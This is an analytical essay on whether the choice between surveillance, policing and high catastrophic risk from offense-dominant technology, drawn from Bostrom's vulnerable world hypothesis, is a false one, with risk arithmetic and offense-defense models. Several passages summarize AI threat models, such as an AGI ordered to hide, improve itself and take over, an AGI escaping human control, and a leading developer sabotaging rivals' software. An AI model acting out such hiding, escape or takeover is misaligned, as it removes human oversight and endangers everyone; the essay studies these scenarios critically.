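# Is the choice between surveillance, policing and high risk a false one? Objections to an argument about offense-dominant technology

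## The argument for a three-way choice

Offense dominance means that causing a given harm is much cheaper or easier than preventing or containing it. Some writers on catastrophic risk fear that an offense-dominant technology will one day give small groups the means to devastate civilization. They argue that society would then have three options. It could monitor whole populations closely enough to intercept anyone preparing an attack (surveillance). It could let a dominant state, a coalition or a world body stop others, by force or threat, from acquiring or using the technology (policing). Or it could live with a high risk of catastrophe. The trilemma is the claim that no other options exist, and its critics call it a false choice. The argument for it comes largely from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, and from later writers who applied similar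 reasoning to artificial intelligence.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom starts his argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by asking what would have happened if physics had been different and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, after the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce.

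Secrecy fails early in the story. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Even if he reaches President Roosevelt and the government bans academic physics, some expelled students guess the reason for the ban, and scientists abroad make the discovery on their own. Confiscating materials also fails, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities burn, survivors give up glass and electricity, and the authorities enforce this with informants, police raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb.

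The story describes a technology against which the usual responses (secrecy, bans, control of materials) all fail. It also shows that in the real case, the difficulty of enrichment protected people at least as much as any policy did. It gives no evidence about how likely such a discovery is.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic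 default condition.

That condition has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Most actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

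Bostrom also defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Relative to population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm of staying in the default condition would outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He thinks repeated destruction on the scale of whole regions would be enough.

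"Easy nukes" illustrates what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, where a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual alone makes devastation extremely likely. Greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. In the other kinds he describes, a technology might give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, lead millions of people to take slightly damaging actions that add up, or cause a disaster that nobody intended. The trilemma is about small actors with great destructive power, so it rests mainly on the Type-1 case.

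### Four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

A vulnerable world need not be a doomed one. Since the hypothesis is conditional, Bostrom can read the possible remedies off its conditions:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that no large population with the usual human spread of motives remains.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

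Bostrom does not consider restricting technology a general solution. Stopping all technological development would require ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which is unrealistic and which he would consider a catastrophe in itself. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and he would gladly discourage research into cheaper ways of enriching uranium. But a delay only helps if adequate protection eventually arrives. If destruction keeps its advantage even at the highest level of technology, the vulnerability will remain when the delay ends.

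Changing people's motives may do little to reduce the risk. If a single willing person can devastate the world, shrinking the apocalyptic residual achieves nothing until it reaches zero. If devastation takes hundreds of willing people, shrinking it helps, but less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. The effect is small because we know so little about how destructive a future technology will be. Suppose the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere in a range of *k* orders of magnitude, each order equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order, so the chance of devastation falls by roughly 0.3/*k*. That is ten percentage points for a range of three orders and five for a range of six. Bostrom does think it would be useful to screen people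 while a technology is still confined to a few laboratories, and to improve relations among the few states able to fight a devastating war.

The remaining options are preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom uses "preventive policing" to mean a state's ability to watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction, including people whom no punishment would deter. In his example, the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device that streams video and sound to the authorities. Global governance means a reliable way of making states cooperate when they have strong reasons not to. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, preventive policing would require global governance, because a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, and somebody would have to be able to overrule it.

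Bostrom uses "preventive policing" for what the trilemma calls surveillance. The trilemma's policing option corresponds to his global governance, which could come from a world institution or one very powerful state. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be satisfactory in theory if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in an emergency.

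Bostrom thinks that people who accept the argument so far should not wait for a particular black ball to come into view before acting. A reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, and international agreements can stall for decades, but the warning might come only days ahead. For example, a laboratory could publish a result, and a blogger could work out how anyone could use it to kill on a mass scale. So in some scenarios the surveillance system has to exist before the technology does.

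### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that it provides a reason to favour surveillance and world government, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The reason must be weighed with others, and he reaches no verdict on either policy. He says little about their downsides but warns readers not to infer that he thinks them small. He does mention some serious ones, including that better social control could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government that fell to a harmful ideology might never allow an alternative. The argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that would cause devastation if left unresolved.

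Readers have often missed these limits. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready*, for example, presents Bostrom as arguing that universal, invasive surveillance is the only defence against a global catastrophe. The misreading is somewhat understandable, because the policy implications listed at the start of his paper include the statement that civilization, to have a general capacity to deal with easy mass destruction, "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Bostrom uses "general" to mean protection against any black ball of this type that might turn up, and he accepts that narrower measures, such as closer control of DNA synthesis, give partial protection against some of them.

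### How the argument became a choice of three

Bostrom mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, as one of several possible sources of a black ball. Later writers made it central to the argument. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an article by Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems can supply the expertise that would-be attackers lack, and that the price of such systems keeps falling. Choussat calls the result "proliferation by default". The article's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. The cult had money and was willing to kill, but its biological weapons failed because its members did not understand what they were working with.

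There is good evidence that AI is getting cheaper, at least for general ability. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that the model size needed to score 35 per cent on a public leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face fell about tenfold in one year. The leaderboard does not measure skill at building weapons, so it is an inference that dangerous capabilities are getting cheaper too. Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that falling costs let more groups reproduce what the leaders could already do, but also help the biggest investors push the frontier further and keep their lead. A leader who stays ahead might use the time to build defences. Those defences would help little if offense dominance holds, because a weaker attacker could still do unacceptable damage to a stronger defender.

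In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd considers whether the leading developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could stop everyone else from building it. Herd supposes that developers learn to make AGI that reliably follows orders and that progress beyond that point is fairly slow, so the first developer to get there has only a modest lead. That developer would have to attempt a "pivotal act", the field's term for a decisive step that keeps others from building the technology. With a modest lead, that means sabotaging rival projects through their software and then monitoring the world for new ones, which might fail or end in nuclear war. If nobody attempts it, AGIs spread until some owner orders one to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd likens the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players,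 in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

One commenter objected that this reasoning is inconsistent, because a pivotal act cannot be so difficult if the first attacker can win. Herd answered that an act can be feasible and still bloody, and that scrupulous leaders will hesitate but ruthless ones will not. After the discussion, Herd expected that the first group to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act despite the danger. The premise of a small lead is also open to doubt. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a slight advantage could grow rapidly once one group automates AI research. If that is right, domination by a single developer or state becomes much more feasible. The trilemma would still hold, since the leader could then choose policing.

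*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, another LessWrong post by Choussat, makes the most direct case for policing. Choussat argues that mutual deterrence can restrain the use of offense-dominant weapons but breaks down as more people own them, and that defence cannot replace it, because a defender has to be ready for every possible weapon while an attacker needs only one that gets through. An attacker could release two pandemics at once, or put a bomb in a shipping container to bypass a missile shield. The remaining solution is to keep others from having the weapons at all, which Choussat calls "preemptive non-proliferation". For AI, this means that a central authority must reach superintelligence first and use its lead to take away everyone else's ability to build such weapons. Choussat expects the United States and China to fill that role together. Ordinary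 people would still have AI, but only in versions that could not help them make weapons.

To support the point about defence, Choussat claims that its cost must grow exponentially with the number of threats and attackers, while the cost of attack grows linearly. The post offers no model for this, and if each new threat needs one new defence, the cost of defence grows linearly too. The argument doesn't depend on exponential growth, because it requires only one cheap weapon that could end civilization and has no affordable defence. Choussat thinks we can already see candidates for such a weapon.

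In the post, Choussat acknowledges that everyone else would depend on the will of a few governments. Choussat thinks this would "probably" be all right, because superintelligence would make it so cheap to keep everyone in comfort that a little altruism among the rulers would be enough. A commenter rejected this picture, arguing that rulers also have an urge to dominate, and that ordinary people won political rights because firearms made them dangerous to their masters. On this view, cheap offense-dominant weapons are in some respects a good thing. Few people would welcome cheap pathogens on those grounds, but the objection shows that the case for monopoly assumes the monopolist is less dangerous than the people it disarms.

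Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, reaches a similarly stark conclusion about a different threat. The attacker is an AGI that has escaped human control, and the defender is a well-behaved AGI under human direction. In many scenarios the defender loses, because attack is easier than defence and people may not trust even a good AGI with the powers it would need. Better cybersecurity, global coordination and more resilient societies seem unlikely to be enough. The remaining options are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that humans can no longer correct, or building a vast defence system after a first disaster. Byrnes doubts that anyone will carry them out. The first and third are forms of policing or close to it. The second is harder to classify, because an AGI would do the policing instead of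 humans.

The three-way choice is a reconstruction from several writers' arguments. Bostrom describes a dangerous default and two remedies. He holds that general protection would require both remedies, but does not say that the world should adopt them. Choussat argues for policing as the alternative to catastrophe. According to the summary on Choussat's LessWrong page, a 2026 post by Choussat calls the vulnerable world hypothesis "likely correct". Herd comes closest to presenting all three options together: a pivotal act, disaster if nobody performs one, and, among the possible ways out, universal surveillance by a coalition of AGIs and their owners. Herd does not present these as a complete list, and also mentions a joint pivotal act by a few like-minded powers and an arrangement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, which has held so far with nine nuclear states.

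### The premises

Put in its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. Some technology will let small actors devastate civilization.
2. Defence cannot contain it.
3. Some actors will use it.
4. Only surveillance or policing can stop them.

It follows that society must accept surveillance, accept policing, or live with a high risk of catastrophe.

Others have also set out the argument in numbered steps, but their conclusions mention only surveillance. Leong (2020), in *Is some kind of minimally-invasive mass surveillance required for catastrophic risk prevention?*, argues that small groups will eventually get superweapons, that someone among the many such groups will then almost certainly use one, and that education could not prevent this without amounting to brainwashing. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* distinguishes the availability of dangerous information from the availability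 of the means to act on it. It also states that the hypothesis supports surveillance only with the added premise that worldwide surveillance is the best way to reduce the risk, and even then it concludes only that people should consider it.

Premises 1 and 2 have to be true of the same technology. A weapon that small groups can build but that vaccines or filters can contain does not support the argument, and neither does an uncontainable weapon that only a large state can build. Stipulating a Type-1 vulnerability also makes premise 2 true by definition, because the term already implies that existing defences fail. Whether any real technology fits that description is an empirical question, and so is how long it would continue to fit, since Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes once protection becomes reasonably affordable.

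Premise 3 is mostly arithmetic. If each of *N* people with access has an independent probability *p* of using the technology, the chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. With *p* at one in a million, the chance is about 0.1 per cent for a thousand people with access, 63 per cent for a million, and more than 99.99 per cent for ten million. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and not everyone who wants to use a weapon would manage to. But if enough people have access, even a much lower *p* makes it almost certain that someone will use the technology. Premise 3 is therefore hard to deny for a technology that is easy to use, and most of the dispute is about the other three premises.

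### Four senses of "false choice"

Critics who call the choice false can mean different things, and a reply that answers one charge may leave another untouched.

They may mean that the options are not exhaustive, because some other response would bring the risk down without mass surveillance or a dominant power. This denies premise 4, or premise 2 if the other response is a defence. Showing that a measure helps is not enough, because a defender of the trilemma can grant that vaccines or laboratory checks lower the risk and still insist that the remaining risk is high. Society would then have taken the high-risk option with some improvements. Much then depends on what level of risk counts as high.

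Critics who call the choice false may also mean that the options are not exclusive. Bostrom would agree, since he thinks some vulnerabilities require both surveillance and global governance. A government could also monitor a few hundred laboratories and leave everyone else alone, or a coalition could police one dangerous material and no others. If the options can be combined and applied to different degrees, the choice is about how much of each to have. This makes it less stark, but the pressure toward more control remains.

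Another objection is that the trilemma lumps unlike cases together. "Offense-dominant technology" could describe both a bomb that destroys one city per use and a pathogen that spreads around the world from a single release. All four premises might hold for the pathogen while one fails for the bomb. Establishing premise 1 with one example and premise 2 with the other therefore doesn't show that both premises hold for either technology.

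The last objection is to how people use the argument. Someone could accept all four premises and still think it unwise to tell governments that they must choose between control and catastrophe, because doing so may give authoritarian governments a justification for powers they wanted anyway. Bostrom concedes that a surveillance system held in reserve would carry a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

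## Whether destructive capability comes in degrees

The trilemma lists the options left to a society once a technology is offense-dominant, as if a sharp line separated safety from exposure. Critics object that the danger from a technology comes in degrees, and that a society can reduce it with many modest measures, none of which involves watching everyone or putting one power in charge. If those measures together bring the risk to a level people can accept, surveillance and policing are not the only ways to avoid high risk. Defenders of the trilemma have to show that modest measures cannot lower the risk far enough.

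### Four quantities in one risk

The phrase "small groups can cause enormous destruction" conflates four quantities: the number of people who have the capability (*N*), the share of them who would use it (*p*), the share of attempts that succeed (*s*), and the harm from each success (*h*). The expected number of successful attacks is *N* × *p* × *s*, and the expected harm is that number times *h*.

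Suppose that ten million people could make a certain weapon, that one in a million of them tries to use it each year, and that 10 per cent of attempts succeed. On average, ten people try each year and one succeeds. Now suppose licensing of equipment cuts the number of capable people tenfold, fear of arrest cuts the share who try tenfold, and better detection cuts the success rate tenfold. The expected number of successful attacks falls to 0.001 a year. If attackers act independently, the chance of at least one success in a year drops from 63 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

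These invented numbers show only how the factors combine, not whether anyone could achieve three tenfold cuts without heavy surveillance. The critics' case is also weaker over long periods, because a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to almost 10 per cent over a century. People might accept that risk if a successful attack destroyed one building, but most would call it high if an attack killed a billion people.

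The factors also affect one another. A licensing scheme mostly stops people who were never going to attack anyone, so a tenfold cut in *N* may remove far fewer than nine in ten attackers. The willing share depends on the harm. Bostrom thinks that far fewer people would use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon than are willing to hack computers maliciously. But he also expects that after one nuclear attack of the "easy nukes" kind, everyone would have the idea in mind, which could raise *p*. An AI system that supplies missing expertise could raise *N* and *s* together, and because the factors are multiplied, these increases would compound just as reductions do.

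Some critics argue mainly that *p* is very small. Many violent groups want something short of catastrophe, such as territory or a change of government, and states can sometimes bargain with them. People who want catastrophe for its own sake are much rarer. They could cause one only if they also had the skill and materials, and a tiny sect cut off from ordinary society may struggle to acquire either. This is a fair reason to doubt that every capability will find a competent user, but it is less reassuring than it seems, since Bostrom can point to Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Besides ideology, he lists revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen as possible motives.

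### Nielsen's spectrum

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, would rather ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or false. In *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the text of a talk on the risks of transformative technology, he describes vulnerability as a spectrum along which humanity moves as its technology and institutions change. In 1900 the great powers could do enormous damage but could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, though keeping up the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. In 2026, he argues, bioengineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at a much lower cost.

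In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen proposed a "Friendly World Hypothesis" at the far end of the spectrum. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. He deliberately made this stronger than the negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, which is only that devastation is not extremely likely. A continuum of positions lies between the two hypotheses, so someone who rejects Bostrom's may still believe in a one-in-five chance of disaster.

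Nielsen argues for the spectrum on the grounds that a technology's destructive power depends on its surroundings. A fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and a building code, and whether a virus causes a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can respond to it. Nielsen notes that the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, while nobody tried to make matches that could not burn houses down. In the terms used above, institutions lowered *s* and *h* without changing *N*.

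Nuclear weapons show the opposite pattern, in which most of the difficulty comes from obtaining one thing, fissile material, which a small group of states controls fairly well. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a kiloton of nuclear yield would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so energy is not what makes bombs expensive. Knowledge is not a reliable barrier either. After the weapons designer Ted Taylor remarked in print that a crude bomb could be very simple, at least two people worked out plausible designs. One strong barrier, such as control of fissile material, can keep *N* near zero without anyone watching the general population.

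A barrier can also disappear suddenly. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But once they learn enough chemistry, any of them can use a little oxygen and an intense spark to light the magnesium, which burns hot enough to pull more oxygen out of the carbon dioxide. The fire then spreads across the sands. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the critics still need to address the possibility that a civilization could be near the dangerous end of the spectrum without knowing it, and that a discovery could move it there faster than any institution could respond.

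Nielsen does not offer the spectrum as reassurance. He thinks it very likely that artificial superintelligence would find some "recipes for ruin", his phrase for simple, cheap, easily followed ways to end humanity or wreak catastrophic damage. So a person can accept that vulnerability comes in degrees and still be as worried as Bostrom. But if it does come in degrees, people have to ask how much each possible measure would change the world's vulnerability and what its drawbacks would be, rather than whether the world has crossed a threshold that justifies drastic measures.

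### Bostrom's reply

Bostrom can answer that his argument already has degrees in it. His definition of a Type-1 vulnerability combines ease of use with destructiveness, and he works through several combinations:

- With "very easy nukes", anyone can build a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. The world is clearly vulnerable.
- With "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability, because the great majority of cities would probably survive, although well-funded terrorists would become much more dangerous.
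- With "moderately easy bio-doom", the same five people need the same year, but they produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

The second and third cases have the same difficulty, and presumably much the same *N*, *p* and *s*. Only *h* differs, and that difference is enough to cross the threshold. Bostrom also treats anarchy as a matter of degree. He accepts that even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and he claims only that civilization must "sufficiently" leave the default condition. The charge of black-and-white thinking is therefore fair against the trilemma as people often state it, but much less fair against Bostrom.

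He also has a stronger reply, that moderate reductions may achieve surprisingly little. The reasoning behind his figure of 5 or 10 per cent for halving the apocalyptic residual applies to cuts of any size. Suppose, as before, that the number of attackers needed is spread evenly over *k* orders of magnitude. Suppose also that today's residual is exactly at the top of that range, so that it is large enough whatever the number turns out to be. A policy that divides the residual by *f* then removes a share log₁₀(*f*)/*k* of the risk.

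| Cut in the number of attackers | Risk removed, range of 3 orders | Risk removed, range of 6 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 5% |
| 10-fold | 33% | 17% |
| 100-fold | 67% | 33% |
| 1,000-fold | 100% | 50% |

Bostrom's own illustration suggests a range near the narrow end. He supposes that a new technology might be about equally likely to let an average individual kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Devastation means the deaths of 15 per cent of roughly eight billion people, or 1.2 billion. That would take 1,200 attackers if each could kill one million people, and one if each could kill everyone, a range of just over three orders of magnitude.

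The formula supports Bostrom against anyone who hopes to solve the problem with better education or mental health care. Halving the number of offenders would be a great success in most fields, but here it would barely reduce the risk. The risk that remains after a cut is also the hardest to deal with, because it comes from technologies so destructive that a handful of attackers would be enough. On the wider range, a thousandfold reduction in offenders only lowers the chance of devastation from near-certainty to 50 per cent, which few people would deny is high.

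But the same formula supports the critics' case once they combine measures. Bostrom's estimate of 5 or 10 per cent covers only a modest change to one factor, the number of people with apocalyptic motives. It doesn't cover large cuts, or cuts to several factors at once. Because the formula uses a logarithm, every tenfold cut removes the same amount of risk, whichever factor it applies to. A tenfold cut in access or in the success rate leaves a tenth as many effective attackers, and a tenfold cut in deaths per attack means devastation requires ten times as many. The three tenfold cuts in the earlier example would remove half of the risk on the wider range and all of it on the narrower one.

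The table's results depend heavily on the assumption that the residual is exactly at the top of the range. If one person in a million is undeterrable, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. If all of them were capable and successful, there would be more than six times the 1,200 attackers needed in the mildest of Bostrom's cases, and the first sixfold cut would not reduce the risk. If the number of effective attackers is already inside the range, the starting risk is lower and each cut removes a larger share of it. For example, if the range covers six orders of magnitude and the number of attackers is at the midpoint, the starting risk is 50 per cent. Halving the attackers then removes a tenth of that risk, and a thousandfold cut removes all of it. The even spread over orders of magnitude is also a guess, which Bostrom introduces with the word "arguably". If weapons needing thousands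 of attackers are much more likely than weapons needing one, moderate measures should do better than in the table.

So the form of the argument alone can't settle the dispute. If intermediate measures can produce cuts of a thousandfold or more, the claim that only surveillance or policing helps is wrong for much of the range, but if they produce only twofold or threefold cuts, Bostrom's pessimism about them is justified.

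### Whether small groups have become more dangerous

Even if destructive capability comes in degrees, that is alarming only if small groups are becoming more destructive, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that they are. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) observed that many people in technology believed small groups could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked at an index of weapon lethality that rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as the AK-47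 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

These observations are useful checks on a story that people often take for granted, but they are quick ones from 2012 and 2018, before AI systems could explain laboratory work to a novice. Dollar cost may also be the wrong measure. One commenter on Hanson's post replied that a thief pays nothing to develop or maintain a weapon. Much the same is true of someone who copies a published method.

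A flat record of past damage would be weak evidence in any case. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack by a small group were 1 per cent a year. The chance of fifty years without one would still be about 60 per cent. A record of that length could rule out an annual risk of 10 per cent with some confidence, but the risks at issue are smaller and may have grown only recently.

Hanson's second worry draws on the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. Extreme and unlikely scenarios can favour more government (a weapon that anyone can build) or less (a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow), and it may be very hard to weigh one against the other. He concludes that the priority should be better governance, so that people can have more of its benefits without suffering abuses in return. A defender of the trilemma could accept this and reply that extreme scenarios deserve attention because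 they account for most of the expected harm. That reply needs some estimate of how likely the scenarios are, which Hanson says is missing.

### One balance or many

Defenders of the trilemma might stop claiming that a safe world suddenly turns dangerous and still hold that whether a technology favours offense or defense settles the matter. The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They were answering critics who said that scholars had no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it.

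In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask how the expected success of an attack changes as both sides invest more in the same proportion. They show that it can change a great deal, so the balance is not a fixed property of a technology. They prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, because any such balance depends on a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors.

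One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. Suppose a program has *V* such flaws and that attackers and defenders each search at random and find *x* of them. The defenders fix what they find, so the attackers can expect to keep *x*(*V* − *x*)/*V* usable flaws. For a program with ten flaws the results are:

- If each side finds one flaw, the attackers keep 0.9 on average.
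- If each finds five, they keep 2.5.
- If each finds nine, they keep 0.9 again.
- If each finds all ten, they keep none.

The attackers and defenders spend equal amounts throughout. When both increase their effort, the attackers benefit at first, because the two sides rarely find the same flaws. Further increases help the defenders, because by then they miss few flaws.

Their model of a ground invasion behaves the same way. For example, a front might have ten points where attackers can strike, and the attackers might need twice the defenders' strength at a point to break through. One unit of force is the most that either side can usefully pack into one point. If each side has one unit, the attackers mass at a single point and 0.8 units get through. With three units each, 1.2 get through. With five units each, none do, because the defenders can put half a unit at every point. Garfinkel and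 Dafoe suggest the fall of France in 1940 as a real case. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border fortifications, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. With twice the resources on both sides, the defense would plausibly have done notably better.

They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling and give sufficient conditions for it. Defenders must be able to hold any point they fully cover, and with enough investment they must be able to cover every point. At lower levels of investment, there must be gaps for attackers to exploit. The attack as a whole must succeed to some extent if it gets through at any point, and fail otherwise.

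Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions. If a ship's crew fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, four per cent of the missiles get through. That is four out of 100, or 40 out of 1,000. More investment on both sides continues to favour the attacker, because the crew cannot keep adding interceptors without some colliding or missing.

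This makes it risky to infer permanent offense dominance from the present state of a contest, because an attacker's advantage may reflect how little the defenders have spent so far. But Garfinkel and Dafoe's models are idealized, and they assume that both sides' investments grow together. A society already outspends a terrorist cell enormously and can still lose if a gap remains, so its safety depends on whether defenders can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens, the case that worries Bostrom most, to future work. Nobody knows whether there are few enough dangerous pathogens for defenders to work through them as they would a list of software flaws.

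Maxwell Tabarrok has defended a more optimistic claim, that the balance rarely changes. Part of his evidence is that deaths in conflict relative to population show no long-run trend across centuries of military invention. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, calls the missing trend interesting but not very reassuring, because deaths do not measure the balance. Theorists expect more wars when offense has the advantage but longer wars when defense has it, and long wars can also kill many people, as trench warfare did in the First World War. Changes in territory might be a better indicator, and they do show a long-run trend. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely held far less than 1 per cent.

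The reply also points out that a temporary advantage can be enough. Many states have destroyed others during a brief period of superiority, and the later return of balance didn't help the losers. The stability that Tabarrok describes may depend on attackers later having to defend against their own inventions. The reply questions whether a hostile AI would always need to do so, and the same doubt applies to people who don't care whether they survive.

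Its last objection is that the worst conflicts have become deadlier. The graph shows no wars before 1600 that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, and several in every century since. A commenter suggested that this is because wars now involve more of the planet at once, which the reply's author accepted as a good point. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5 per cent of the population, a larger share than most modern wars, but it added little to the world total. If so, the graph may reflect the size of states and alliances more than the power of weapons. A stable rate of loss could also mean that people build fewer valuable things where they cannot protect them. The graph also could not include a swing large enough to end civilization, because nobody would be there to study it afterwards.

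Even within one field, researchers struggle to define the offense-defense balance. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then asked how AI might affect each. He concluded that it is "probably not feasible or even desirable to define a single offense-defense balance". People use the term for the likelihood of conflict, the money each side spends, the damage done, the power to coerce, and the daily nuisance of security measures such as remembering passwords. These can move in different directions. For example, a small state that can threaten a large one's computers gains influence even if it attacks less often. Cost, the basis of the classic definition, is also hard to measure, since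 published estimates for offensive cyber operations differ by six orders of magnitude.

Lohn expects AI to help attackers in some respects, help defenders in others and leave some things unchanged. For example, AI may speed up the writing of software patches, but organizations often take much longer to install a patch than developers take to write it. Lohn would therefore ask how AI will shift the balance and how policy can push it toward defense, rather than which side is ahead.

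A greater advantage for offense may not always be worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because they can deter attack with few arms. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to keep the peace and any war they fight is large. When offense has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less destructive, so the states do better than when its advantage is moderate. The result applies to governments that weigh gains against losses and survive their wars, so it does not extend to individuals who cannot be deterred or to a weapon whose first use would leave no survivors.

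A cost ratio also leaves out how much damage an attack can do. Spraying graffiti on a wall is far cheaper than guarding every wall in a city, so graffiti is offense-dominant, but no one proposes a world government to stop it. Cities clean the walls and can tolerate the remaining graffiti because each act of vandalism damages only one wall.

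## Bounded and unbounded harm

Bounded harm is damage that has a ceiling per use and stops unless the attacker acts again. Graffiti is a mild example. Unbounded harm spreads or compounds by itself, so one use could devastate civilization, though the harm need not be infinite. Critics object that the trilemma treats these two kinds of harm alike. After a bounded attack, a society can recover, work out what happened and make the next attack harder, which gives it an option besides surveillance, policing and a high risk of catastrophe. If these critics are right, the trilemma holds at most for unbounded harms.

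### Local harm and ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) drew a similar line between harm that stays localized and harm that spreads until it is widespread and irreversible, which they call ruin. When harm is localized, decision-makers can estimate the risks from past data and weigh them against the benefits, and a miscalculation does limited damage. Where ruin is possible, Taleb and colleagues would forbid an activity unless whoever proposes it can show with near-certainty that it is safe.

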